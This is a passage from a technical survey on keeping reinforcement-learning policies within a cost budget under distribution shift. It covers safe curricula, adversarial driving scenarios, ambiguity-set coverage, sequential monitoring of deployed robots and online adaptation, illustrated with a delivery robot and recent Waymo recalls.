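The opposite approach starts with easy scenarios so that the policy causes less harm while it learns. A curriculum based only on reward may not achieve this. In Koprulu and colleagues' maze experiment, one such curriculum moved the goals towards their final positions by the shortest route, which placed many of them in hazards. The agent then had to either incur high costs or avoid the hazards and fail to reach those goals.

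Their Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG) has three phases:

1. Favor scenarios with low costs until the median cost in a buffer of successful scenarios falls below a threshold.
2. Favor scenarios with high rewards until the median reward rises above a second threshold.
3. Move towards the target distribution, adding scenarios only if the policy meets both thresholds there.

At each step, SCG chooses the distribution closest to the target in Wasserstein distance, subject to limits on cost, reward and how far it moves from scenarios that have already gone well.

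Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with eight alternatives on the maze and two robot navigation tasks. On all three, the median SCG run ended with zero cost and the highest success rate. Among the methods that achieved this on a given task, SCG also had the lowest total violation during training. Training on the target distribution from the start did not reliably produce a good policy. On one task, skipping the first phase led to unsafe final policies in several runs, and skipping the first two phases led to the most violations during training.

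These experiments hardly test whether SCG enforces the budget on the right mix, because the budget was always zero. A policy that meets a zero budget on one mix meets it on every mix of the same scenarios. With a positive budget, the curriculum could make the multiplier λ too low. Suppose the delivery robot used SCG with its cost threshold set to the budget of 1. The third phase would not add crowded trips, because their cost is 9. The multiplier would respond only to routine trips, whose cost is 0.5, and could fall to zero without the robot learning to be gentler in crowds.

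SCG's cost threshold is separate from the budget, so a designer could raise the threshold to admit crowded trips. SCG also assumes that the target distribution is known, so the designer could draw a separate sample from it to update λ. This sampling only takes extra computation in a simulator, but on a real robot it would expose an untrained policy to the costly scenarios that the curriculum is meant to postpone.

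### Training from states that may be unsafe

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran use safety certificates to choose where to train next. They first train a policy normally, run it for 1,000 episodes, and label each episode safe or unsafe. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and can generate similar examples, turns each state into a short list of numbers. In this compressed space, they fit a strict and a loose boundary around the states that appear safe. They call the states between the two boundaries "tentatively unsafe".

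The second phase of training concentrates on these tentatively unsafe states. If the simulator can start an episode in any state, episodes can begin directly in one of them. Otherwise, the method selects the original starting states from which the policy tended to reach them. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe episode in two standard simulated tasks, controlling a four-legged robot and balancing a pole on a cart.

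| Training | Four-legged robot | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11–0.41 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Longer ordinary training | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Tentatively unsafe states | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |

The method has the lowest upper bound on both tasks, though an earlier adversarial method comes close on the cart task. An upper bound of 0.18 is still weak for an expected-cost budget. If the delivery robot had at most a 0.18 chance of any near-collision on a trip, and no trip could have more than 10 near-collisions, the bound would guarantee only that the expected cost is at most 1.8.

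The bounds also depend on where the episodes begin. Prashant and Easwaran assume that, from each starting state, a policy produces training episodes representative of those in deployment, which rules out changes such as worn tyres. They also assume that every starting state is safe, and suggest removing any unsafe ones from training, but the warehouse would still have blocked aisles. The second phase also changes the starting distribution, so the engineer should calculate the final bounds using starting states sampled as often as they will occur in deployment.

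### Driving policies trained on adversarial traffic

Adversarial training can move the scenario mix very far from ordinary traffic. In the driving experiments of Mei and colleagues, the chance that an episode creates a new adversarial scenario reaches 90% halfway through training. They used 480 short traffic recordings from Waymo, 382 for training and 98 for testing. The reward penalized crashes, but the policy had no separate budget. The table shows the results in ordinary and adversarial traffic.

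| Training scenarios | Crash rate, ordinary | Crash rate, adversarial | Mean cost, ordinary | Mean cost, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 18.7% | 40.3% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial | 16.0% | 35.8% | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial but solvable | 14.8% | 33.3% | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Solvable, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.40 | 0.59 |

Training in adversarial traffic also made the policy safer in ordinary traffic. The full method has a clear advantage over training on recorded traffic, but the benefit of removing unsolvable scenarios is less certain, because the difference it made to crash rates in ordinary traffic was about as large as the variation between runs. Given the costs in the table, every policy would meet a budget of 0.5 in ordinary traffic, but none would in adversarial traffic. λ therefore needs its own sample, because if it were updated on adversarial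 episodes, it would keep rising for policies that already met the intended budget.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average of a signal called fear, which combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the model's uncertainty. When fear is too high during training, a separately trained expert policy takes over, and the main policy learns from its actions. On 100 held-out scenarios, without the expert, the main policy had a collision rate of 8.8% in ordinary traffic and 13.2% in adversarial traffic, compared with 21.2% and 43.8% for a standard algorithm. On the 400 training scenarios, the main policy's rates were 4.8% and 9.1%, so it was less safe on unfamiliar roads even in ordinary traffic.

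The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the constraint, because the expert also taught the policy to avoid collisions. The multiplier responds to the average fear over stored training data, which differs from deployment. Adversarial traffic raises this average, while the expert's takeovers may lower it by steering the car away from dangerous states that the policy would have reached alone. Average fear could therefore meet its limit in training and still exceed it when the policy drives without help.

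Two other methods that train a driving policy under attack apply their constraints to opposite parts of the data. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distorts what the car observes but limits collision risk on undistorted observations, so that adversarial training does not make ordinary driving worse. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) constrains the policy only on attacked samples, to leave ordinary driving as unrestricted as possible, and its constraint regularizes the policy instead of limiting expected cost. The first approach is the better one to follow for a cost budget on ordinary traffic, because it keeps the attacks out of the data used to enforce the constraint.

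The gains on held-out scenarios also vary. *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to choose which vehicles should threaten the car, and training on the resulting scenarios halved the collision rate compared with training on normal ones. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), further training on adversarial scenarios reduced failures by 43% to 100% on the scenarios used for tuning, but by only 30% to 37.5% on separate test scenarios. The policy also accelerated much less on the test scenarios, so some of its improvement there may have come from driving more cautiously, which can lower the cost of an unfamiliar scenario but also reduces the reward.

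## Judging whether the chosen set covers the real deployment

A policy trained against an ambiguity set U will meet its budget in deployment if two premises hold:

1. Coverage: the deployment distribution Q lies in U.
2. Budget: the policy's expected cost is at most d for every distribution in U.

If the chosen set contains the deployment distribution Q, and the policy meets the budget d for every distribution in the set, then E_Q[g] ≤ d, as long as the per-scenario costs g in deployment are the ones used to check the budget. Robust training and tests on fresh scenarios support the claim that the policy meets the budget. Whether the set contains Q depends on future streets, customers and weather, and more simulation adds no evidence about that.

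### What training data can justify

A radius based on sampling error, like those in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020), shrinks to zero as the log grows. According to *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024), most work on robust optimization addresses either sampling error or risk-averse objectives, rather than a change in the source of the data between training and use.

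With such a radius, collecting more data can make the coverage premise false. The delivery robot has two kinds of trip, so the 95% KL radius after n logged trips is about 1.92/n. If 10% of December trips are crowded, the December mix has a KL divergence of 0.021 from the training mix, and the set excludes it once the log has more than about 93 trips.

The set can be centered on a forecast instead of the log. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) predicts a distribution from past observations and side information, then predicts a radius around it. The guarantee requires only that such sets contain the true distribution at the stated rate. The delivery company could center its December set on last December's mix and check how often sets built the same way would have contained the actual mix in earlier months. This check isn't possible for a city where the robot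 has never worked, because there are no earlier months to use.

The coverage premise is also stronger than necessary. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) points out that if the scenario includes a continuous quantity such as friction, a KL set around the recorded values never contains the true distribution, even without a shift. The budget is still safe if the set contains some distribution with an expected cost at least as high as the true one. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise distinguishes covering an average cost from containing the whole distribution. A deployment outside the set is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove a breach. In the home-energy study, the shifted trips were about 26 radii away and the controllers still charged the car.

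### How a deployment can fall outside the set

The simplest failure is a familiar kind of shift that is larger than the set allows. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, compared 648 crash reports from Waymo's driverless cars in four US cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate was 5.59 reports per million miles, but it ranged from 2.90 in Phoenix to 10.15 in Austin. If the operator had set a budget of 6 reports per million miles, moving 5.7% of the fleet's miles from Phoenix to Austin would have raised the overall rate to that limit. The city rates are approximate because Jang divided the miles between cities according to their shares of all driving up to December 2025. This probably understates recent mileage in Austin, where the service is newer, and so overstates its crash rate.

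New types of scenario are harder to anticipate. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, covers the resulting recall of 3,791 vehicles. Such an event can contradict either premise. If training had no deep water on fast roads, the coverage premise failed. If training did include it, the cost estimate for that scenario was probably wrong, and a wider set would not have helped.

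A set can also appear to cover a shift because the engineer left out a feature. Suppose the robot's log records whether a trip was crowded, but not whether it went through busy pavements (4% of trips, cost 7 each) or street markets (1%, cost 17 each). If every crowded trip now goes through a market, the recorded mix is still 95% routine and 5% crowded. Its distance from training is zero, so every set contains it, but the expected cost has risen from 0.925 to 1.325.

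Features can also coincide more often while each stays as common as before. Suppose 10% of trips are wet, independently of crowds, and a crowded trip costs 8 when dry and 18 when wet. The average over crowded trips is again 9. If all the crowded trips instead fall on wet days, the expected cost rises to 1.375. Crowds and rain are no more frequent, so an engineer who checks each feature separately would see no shift.

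*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) proposes specifying explicitly which parts of the distribution can change. In a medical example, the age of patients and the rate at which doctors order a test for a given patient change together, while everything else stays fixed. This avoids the excessive caution of a divergence set over all the features, but the modeller has to anticipate which changes might occur together.

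During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars faced dark traffic signals, heavy congestion and police officers directing traffic, all at the same time. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests a confirmation check first. So many cars made requests at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this delay.

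### When the deployment responds to the policy

In San Francisco, the other agents on the road included copies of the same policy. Stanford CIS, a law-school technology center, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them might require moving particular cars first. Treating each car as independent makes it difficult to clear them in order. It also makes the cost estimates unreliable, because g(ξ) for one car depends on how many others are nearby and what they do.

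People may also change their behavior in response to the new robot. Suppose robust training has lowered the delivery robot's cost on crowded trips from 9 to 5.5, so that it meets its budget of 1 with up to 10% crowded trips. Pedestrians learn that the new robot always gives way, and they stop stepping aside. If 12% of trips now count as crowded, the expected cost is 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 5.5 = 1.10, which is over budget. The engineer chose the 10% limit from logs of the old robot, which people avoided, so those logs were poor evidence of how people would behave around the new one.

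With such responses, the deployment distribution Q_π depends on the policy π. A small change to the policy then changes the expected cost in two ways:

change in cost = Σ Q_π(ξ) × (change in g(ξ)) + Σ (change in Q_π(ξ)) × g(ξ).

Robust training with a fixed set includes only the first term, so it can keep making the robot gentler while the second term pushes the cost up. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Multimodal Decision-Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2024) lets the ambiguity set depend on the decision. Applying this to a robot requires a model of how pedestrians will react, which the company can hardly estimate before people have encountered robots running the new policy. A small trial would give some evidence, but people may behave differently once they see the robots every day.

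### The breaking radius

A policy's breaking radius is the smallest shift that exhausts its budget:

min D(Q, P) over every Q with E_Q[g] ≥ d,

where D is the chosen distance. For the original delivery robot, it is about 0.009 in total variation and 0.0008 in KL divergence.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, study the KL version, which they call stability. The inequality behind the KL worst case also gives this radius. For any θ ≥ 0 and any Q that reaches the budget,

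KL(Q‖P) ≥ θ E_Q[g] − ln E_P[e^(θg)] ≥ θd − ln E_P[e^(θg)].

The breaking radius is the largest value of the right side over all θ, so the engineer can compute it from the recorded costs by searching over θ alone. For the robot, the largest value occurs when θ is about 0.02.

Namkoong and colleagues argue that people can judge an acceptable loss of performance but not the size of a distribution shift. The engineer should therefore show a site manager the mixes that exhaust the budget, not the radius itself. Suppose busy pavements gain a percentage points of all trips and street markets gain b, both at the expense of routine trips. The robot reaches its budget when

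6.5a + 16.5b = 7.5.

The closest such mix in KL divergence has a of about 0.4 and b of about 0.3. The closest in total variation raises only the share of markets, from 1% to about 1.45%. The engineer can therefore ask whoever signs the delivery contracts whether more than one trip in 69 will go through a market next season if busy pavements stay at 4%. That person can answer from the order book, but should see the whole line, because the closest mix may not be the most likely.

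Like a KL set, the KL breaking radius leaves out scenarios that never appeared in training. If the engineer adds the loading bay, with a cost of 20, the total variation radius falls from 0.009 to 0.004, or about one trip in 260. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) assigns one penalty to reweighting examples and another to altering them, then finds the combination with the lowest total penalty that reaches a chosen error rate. For the robot, this could reveal a danger from larger crowds as well as from more frequent ones.

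The radius is also an estimate. After 1,000 trips, the robot's measured cost is 0.075 below the budget, with a standard error of at least 0.058. The true breaking radius could therefore be zero, so the engineer should calculate the estimate from an upper confidence bound on the cost. When the limit is far above the average cost, the estimate depends on rare, high-cost episodes. Namkoong and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. For exponentially distributed costs, halving the error takes about four times as much data if the limit is up to twice the mean, but about 16 times as much if the limit is four times the mean.

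*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers such measures more intuitive than a preset radius. These measures also give some warning of real failures. In a simulated queue, Namkoong and colleagues compared a trained neural network with a simple rule based on delay costs and service rates. The network had a slightly lower average cost (1,869 against 1,904) but a smaller breaking radius (0.225 against 0.236). When they changed the arrival and service rates in five ways, the simple rule was more robust.

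They also trained three models on 2015 survey data to predict doctor visits and tested them on later years. The models had error rates of about 15% and breaking radii of 0.64, 0.71 and 0.97. The model with the smallest radius deteriorated badly, largely because it relied on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed over time. The other two held up about equally well, even though their radii differed. The breaking radius is therefore more useful for finding a dangerous shift than for ranking policies.

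### A review procedure

Before deployment, a reviewer can test the coverage premise in four steps:

1. Reconstruct the scenario mix for every earlier month and site, and check which of them would have exhausted the budget.
2. Leave out one site or season at a time, choose the set and train the policy without it, and compare the predicted worst case with the cost measured there.
3. Run the policy on shifts outside the set, especially towards costly or new scenarios.
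4. Retrain at several radii and report the reward lost at each.

Reconstructing past mixes requires a count of all trips, including those without incidents, because a rise in near-collisions could come from more crowds, more deliveries or worse performance by the robot. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites a checklist for studies of automated driving that includes matching crashes with the amount of driving and accounting for geography, road type and operating conditions.

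The table applies a simple version of the second step to Jang's data. It compares each city's rate of crash reports per million miles with the combined rate of the other three cities and with the highest rate among those three.

| City left out | Its own rate | Combined rate of the others | Highest rate among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.98 | 4.95 | 10.15 |
| Phoenix | 2.90 | 7.41 | 10.15 |
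| Los Angeles | 7.23 | 5.12 | 10.15 |
| Austin | 10.15 | 5.28 | 7.23 |

The combined rate is a poor prediction for every city. A set containing every mix of the other three cities would give a high enough worst case for every city except Austin. This test always fails for the site with the highest rate, because that rate exceeds the worst case calculated from the other sites. A company with only a few sites therefore cannot use the test to show that its set will cover the next one.

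Jang's more flexible models, which give each city its own rate, predicted the omitted cities much better than a single pooled rate. But before any driving data from Miami was included, one of these models gave a 95% interval for Miami of 0.045 to 11.3 crash reports per million miles. Its median prediction of 0.68 was far below the lowest rate in the four cities, so a reviewer should not rely on it.

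The reviewer should retrain the policy at each radius in the second step too, because a wider set produces a different policy with different costs. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* recomputes the decision for every candidate radius, then selects a radius by how often the resulting certificates hold on separate batches. It does not assume that a larger radius always covers more batches.

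A test outside the set is informative only if the policy could fail it. The study of decision-dependent sets tried three changes in demand, but two of them lowered its method's costs. A policy with a runtime guard also needs a test with the guard off, because otherwise the reviewer cannot tell whether the policy or the guard kept costs within the budget.

The last step may resolve a disagreement about how large the radius should be. In the earlier problem with starts A and B, meeting the budget under every possible mix reduced the reward from 0.90 to 0.86. If the company can accept that loss, it doesn't need to estimate how common B will become. If the reward falls steeply as the radius grows, better forecasts or an operating limit may be worth paying for.

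### Ambiguity sets and the alternatives

Ambiguity sets are most useful when an engineer knows roughly how large a shift could be but not its direction. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares them with robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable cost and limits how quickly the cost may exceed it as the shift grows. The paper's error bounds favor ambiguity sets when only the size of the shift is known, because the radius can be set to that size. But a company with enough records to estimate the size usually knows something about the direction too. It may know, for example, that streets are more crowded in December. If the set doesn't reflect this, the policy gives up reward to guard against unlikely mixes of scenarios.

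If the robot meets the cost limit in each scenario separately, it also meets the limit under any mix of them. The coverage premise then requires only that the list of scenarios is complete and their costs are right. But the robot would have to reduce its cost on crowded trips from 9 to 1, which may be impossible or may make it too slow to be useful.

Operating limits can make the chosen set cover the real deployment by keeping the system out of some scenarios. After the flooding incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding, while a permanent remedy was still in development. Regulators can also impose limits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes powers to restrict a fleet's size and speed, and the locations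 and weather in which it operates.

These limits work only if the operator can recognize the excluded scenarios in advance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but in May seven cars entered construction lanes near San Francisco. The company restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume it in late June. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars entered a closed section of another California freeway in November, and the state barred the fleet from its freeways. Waymo said the recent freeway incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

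A limit broad enough to be reliable can rule out many trips. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo responded by suspending driverless freeway trips across the country, which affected five of its 13 operating areas. The suspension also changes the scenario mix, because freeway trips move to ordinary streets. The engineer has to recalculate the expected cost for the trips that remain.

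Hard runtime constraints override dangerous actions whatever the scenario mix, as the charging rule did in the home-energy study. But they work only if the system recognizes the danger, and one rule can interfere with another. According to NHTSA's filing on the construction zones, the cars may have failed to recognize the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The confirmation checks in San Francisco, also a precaution, caused delays when many cars needed them at once.

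Changing a rule requires new tests. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Investigators are now asking whether the software update failed to stop cars from passing school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

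When methods are combined, each has to achieve less. Suppose 15% of the delivery robot's requested trips would be crowded, and the dispatcher refuses those it recognizes in advance. With the original policy, crowded trips can make up at most 5.9% of accepted trips, so the dispatcher has to recognize about 65% of them. With the robust policy, which has a cost of 5.5 per crowded trip, it has to recognize only 37%. Both figures depend on the assumption that the crowds it misses are no worse than those it recognizes.

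## Detecting a breached budget in deployment and adapting the policy

Only real trips can show whether the crowds the dispatcher misses are worse than those it recognizes, so the company has to log every trip. The log should contain the trip's total cost, the scenario features known beforehand, those the robot encountered, and every step at which a runtime guard overrode the policy. The company should also count near-collisions the way it did in training, because a robot whose sensors miss half of them may seem to be within budget when it isn't. More frequent overrides can reveal trouble while the recorded cost is still low. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* recommends reporting the override rate for a similar reason.

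Scenarios unlike any in training need a separate flag. The first trip through the loading bay proves that the mix of scenarios has changed, but the risk of exceeding the budget depends on how often such trips occur and how much cost each one incurs.

### Watching the mix and watching the cost

Suppose crowded trips rise from 5% to 15%, so that the expected cost is 1.775 against a budget of 1. No trip costs more than 10. The Hoeffding bound used for certification also works in the other direction. After n trips, with 95% confidence, the expected cost is at least

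C̄ − 10 √(ln 20 / 2n).

If the measured average C̄ is 1.775 near-collisions per trip, the test needs about 250 trips to detect that the robot has exceeded its budget of 1. By then the robot has had about 190 more near-collisions than the budget allows. Even if the true average is 1.775, the test misses the breach about half the time at 250 trips, because the measured average often falls below the true one. Detecting the breach 95% of the time takes nearly 500 trips.

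The tighter kl bound cuts the typical detection delay from 250 trips to about 108. Monitoring the share of crowded trips is faster still. Expected cost reaches the budget when that share is 5.9%, and after about 56 trips the same kind of bound shows that the share is higher. The company may not have to wait for the trips, because its order book can show where the robot will go next week.

But tracking the mix of scenarios doesn't detect a rise in cost within a scenario. If worn brakes raise the cost of routine trips from 0.5 to 1.3, the overall expected cost rises to about 1.69 while the mix stays the same as in training. A monitor that reacts to any change in the mix also raises false alarms, for example when the company moves its morning deliveries to the evening.

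In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue for raising an alarm only when the expected loss has risen by more than a stated tolerance or passed a fixed limit, such as a cost budget. In their tests on distorted images of handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image looked like the mildest distortion but was the only one that consistently harmed the classifier, which shows why people should not judge the harm by eye.

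*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to robots. It trains a policy with a PAC-Bayes bound on its performance and treats a violation of that bound as evidence of a shift. In grasping and drone experiments, the method detected harmful shifts within a handful of trials and did not flag changes that left the task unaffected. A policy can violate its training bound and still be within budget, so the company should also test against the budget.

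### Checking after every trip

The 5% limit on false alarms holds only for a single test at a sample size fixed in advance, because each further check is another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with an ordinary 90% lower bound on an average. The bound was wrong about 10% of the time when they checked it once, as intended. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

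Continuous monitoring requires a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously with the stated probability. The simplest way to build one is to split the 5% error probability between the checks, giving the i-th check a share proportional to 1/i². With a Hoeffding test every 50 trips, detecting the robot's breach then takes about 750 trips. Splitting it this way is wasteful because successive checks use mostly the same data.

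A better method treats monitoring as a bet against the claim that the policy is within budget. Start with a stake of M = 1, and after each trip multiply it by

1 + λ (C − 1),

where C is the trip's cost, 1 is the budget, and λ is a betting fraction between 0 and 1 (not the Lagrange multiplier). If the expected cost of every trip is at most 1, given all the earlier ones, M does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that M ever reaches 20 to one in 20. With λ = 0.1, a crowded trip that costs 9 multiplies M by 1.8, and a routine trip that costs 0.5 multiplies it by 0.95. When 15% of trips are crowded, M reaches 20 after about 70 trips. Repeating the calculation with other values in place of the budget, and keeping those for which M has stayed below 20, gives a confidence sequence for a constant expected cost.

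M shrinks while the policy is within budget, which delays the alarm if the shift comes late. If the shift comes after 1,000 trips with the training mix, M has fallen to about four billionths and takes about 500 more trips to reach 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy from the statistician Gary Lorden, which starts a new test at every trip and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. False alarms will then eventually occur, but with an alarm threshold of 1,000 they come at least 1,000 trips apart on average.

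| Monitor | Trips until the alarm | Expected excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| One Hoeffding test | 250 | 190 |
| Hoeffding tests every 50 trips, with the 5% divided | 750 | 580 |
| Bet that starts when the mix shifts | 70 | 54 |
| Bet that starts 1,000 trips before the shift | 500 | 390 |
| New bet at every trip, threshold 1,000 | 160 | 120 |

The betting figures are based on every trip costing exactly the average for its kind, with no delay in learning the cost. If the company finds near-collisions by reviewing video once a week, the alarm may be delayed by up to a week.

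The company must also decide which trips the budget averages over. After 1,000 trips averaging 0.925, the average of all trips stays within budget for another 97 trips at 1.775. A monitor of the running average would therefore let low costs in spring offset high costs in December, while a monitor that places a new bet at every trip would not.

The same method can check a safety certificate within an episode. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) monitor a barrier function, a danger score that should not rise on average if the certificate is right. They adjust the betting fraction to recent changes in the score and let the alarm threshold vary over the episode. For a 5% false-alarm limit, their early-warning setting would start the threshold at about 7.4 instead of 20, which detects a bad certificate sooner but raises the false-alarm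 limit to almost 14%.

In a test on a robot policy that takes images and language as input, linking the alarm to a preset intervention reduced unsafe runs and took 0.43 milliseconds per step. The alarm means the certificate is probably wrong, but a robot can approach a hazard without triggering the alarm.

### Small breaches and rare accidents

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that smaller increases in expected loss take longer to detect. For the single Hoeffding test, the number of trips needed is inversely proportional to the square of the excess. If only 8% of trips are crowded, the expected cost is 1.18 and detection takes about 4,600 trips. The total excess by then is about 830, more than four times the total for the larger breach.

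A breach caused by rare, severe costs is even harder to detect. Suppose the mix stays as in training, but one trip in 1,000 now ends in a crash with an added cost of 850. The expected cost is again 1.775. The first 1,000 trips have a 37% chance of including no crash, and the log would then look just like one from a policy within budget. A Hoeffding test would need about 1.8 million trips, because its margin grows with the largest possible cost. Even a bet with the best fixed λ takes about 2,000 trips, in which about two crashes are expected. The company should therefore also watch for warning signs that occur more often than crashes, such as hard braking or coming very close to pedestrians.

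### What to do after an alarm

Stopping the robot or narrowing its use works at once and needs no estimate of the new mix. The dispatcher could refuse enough crowded trips to bring their share back below 5.9%, or the robot could switch to a more cautious policy. This is the right first response unless stopping is dangerous, as it can be for a car in traffic.

Retraining with a tighter budget is simple but may leave the robot as exposed to crowds as before.

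Re-solving the problem for the measured mix of starts reduces cost where it is needed, because the best policy depends on how often each start occurs. But the measurement may be poor. If 8 of the 56 trips before an alarm were crowded, the true share could be between about 7% and 26%. With a routine cost of 0.5, a policy can average 3.8 near-collisions per crowded trip and stay within budget if 15% of trips are crowded, but only 2.4 if 26% are. An alarm also tends to follow an unlucky run, so the trips just before it make the shift look larger than it is. The engineer should collect more trips under restricted use, train against the whole range of plausible shares, and certify the new policy on fresh scenarios.

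Adapting a policy online avoids the wait for retraining, but the policy then learns from real trips, whose costs count towards the budget. The three methods below handle this very differently.

### Blending in a better policy

Ni and Kamgarpour start from one policy that is safe in every training task. During training, they also store a high-reward policy for each of a set of representative tasks, along with the reward and cost that it and the safe policy should have there. For the delivery robot, the tasks could be different mixes of trips. In deployment, the algorithm

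1. picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate, but runs only the safe policy at first;
2. compares the average reward and cost with the stored predictions, and discards the candidate if they differ by more than chance and the training error allow;
3. if they still agree after enough episodes, runs the candidate in a small share of episodes, chosen so that the blend stays within budget even if the candidate's cost is very high;
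4. repeats the comparison and raises the share until the candidate runs almost all the time.

With high probability, every policy that Ni and Kamgarpour's method deploys during adaptation satisfies the safety constraint. But the guarantee covers only tasks drawn from the training distribution, so it would not cover a December busier than any training task. They leave distribution shift to future work.

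The theoretical algorithm is also very slow. Suppose γ = 0.9, costs are at most 1 per step, and the safe policy is 1 unit under budget. With 100,000 episodes planned and δ = 0.001, the algorithm runs the safe policy about 63,000 times before it first tries the candidate, and then uses the candidate in less than 5% of episodes. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no method can do much better on the hardest problems of this kind.

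In their grid-world test, all the methods stayed within budget on ten new tasks, and their method lost about half as much reward during learning as the best alternative did. The tasks differed only in how often a random action replaced the chosen one. A policy that was safe in the noisiest grid was safe in all of them, but few real problems have such a clear worst case.

### Learning from the record of past episodes

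In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that adapts without changing its parameters. Its input includes the states, actions, rewards and costs of earlier episodes in the same task, so it can learn where the hazards are and avoid them next time. The remaining budget is also an input, so an engineer can lower the budget after an alarm without retraining the network.

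Training requires the expected cost of each episode in a sequence to stay within budget. A single Lagrange multiplier responds to the episode with the largest excess, and the penalty applies only to episodes over budget, so low-cost later episodes cannot offset high-cost early ones. The stable points of an idealized version of this training are provably the best policies that meet the constraint, but this does not guarantee safety on a new task.

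Moeini and colleagues tested the method on layouts that differed systematically from those in training. In a 9 × 9 grid, the agent could see neither the goal nor the 25 obstacles. The obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in the test. Reward rose and cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. This is good evidence that the test layout need not match the training layouts, although the robot and the kind of task stayed the same. The falling cost also means the agent discovers hazards partly by running into them.

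A follow-up, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), adds a Lagrange multiplier, which rises after each deployment episode that exceeds the budget and falls after each one that stays below it. A higher multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. The multiplier therefore responds to deployment costs instead of training costs, but it starts at zero, so the first episode has no extra protection. The method had a lower mean cost than its baseline in all five environments and a lower final reward in four. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee that costs stay within the budget.

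Their results also show why logging only the mean cost is not enough. For a simulated four-legged robot, the method exceeded the budget in 18% of episodes, compared with 36% for the baseline, but its violations were about twice as large, so the average excess per episode was the same. For a simulated two-legged runner, the mean cost fell while violations became more frequent.

### Filtering actions as the dynamics change

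*Adaptive Shielding* is designed for changed dynamics, such as worn tyres. Before deployment, it learns basis functions from recorded motion. In deployment, it predicts the next state as a weighted sum of these functions and fits the weights to recent transitions with one small least-squares calculation. The policy receives the weights as an input. When the robot is near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and checks whether that state is safe by a margin based on recent prediction errors. It then picks one of the safest actions that pass this check, or the least dangerous action if none passes.

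If each unsafe step costs 1, the long-run average cost per step is at most

δ + ε (1 − δ),

where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds its margin and ε reflects how often no safe action is available. The tests set δ to 2%. Over 1,000 steps, that allows a cost of 20 if a safe action always exists, which would meet a budget of 25. If none exists at 1% of steps, the bound is almost 30. A busier street can raise ε even when the predictions are perfect, so the shield does not remove the danger of a changed mix. The bound also requires the error margins to stay accurate after the shift, which is least certain in the first moments, when the shield has few transitions to learn from.

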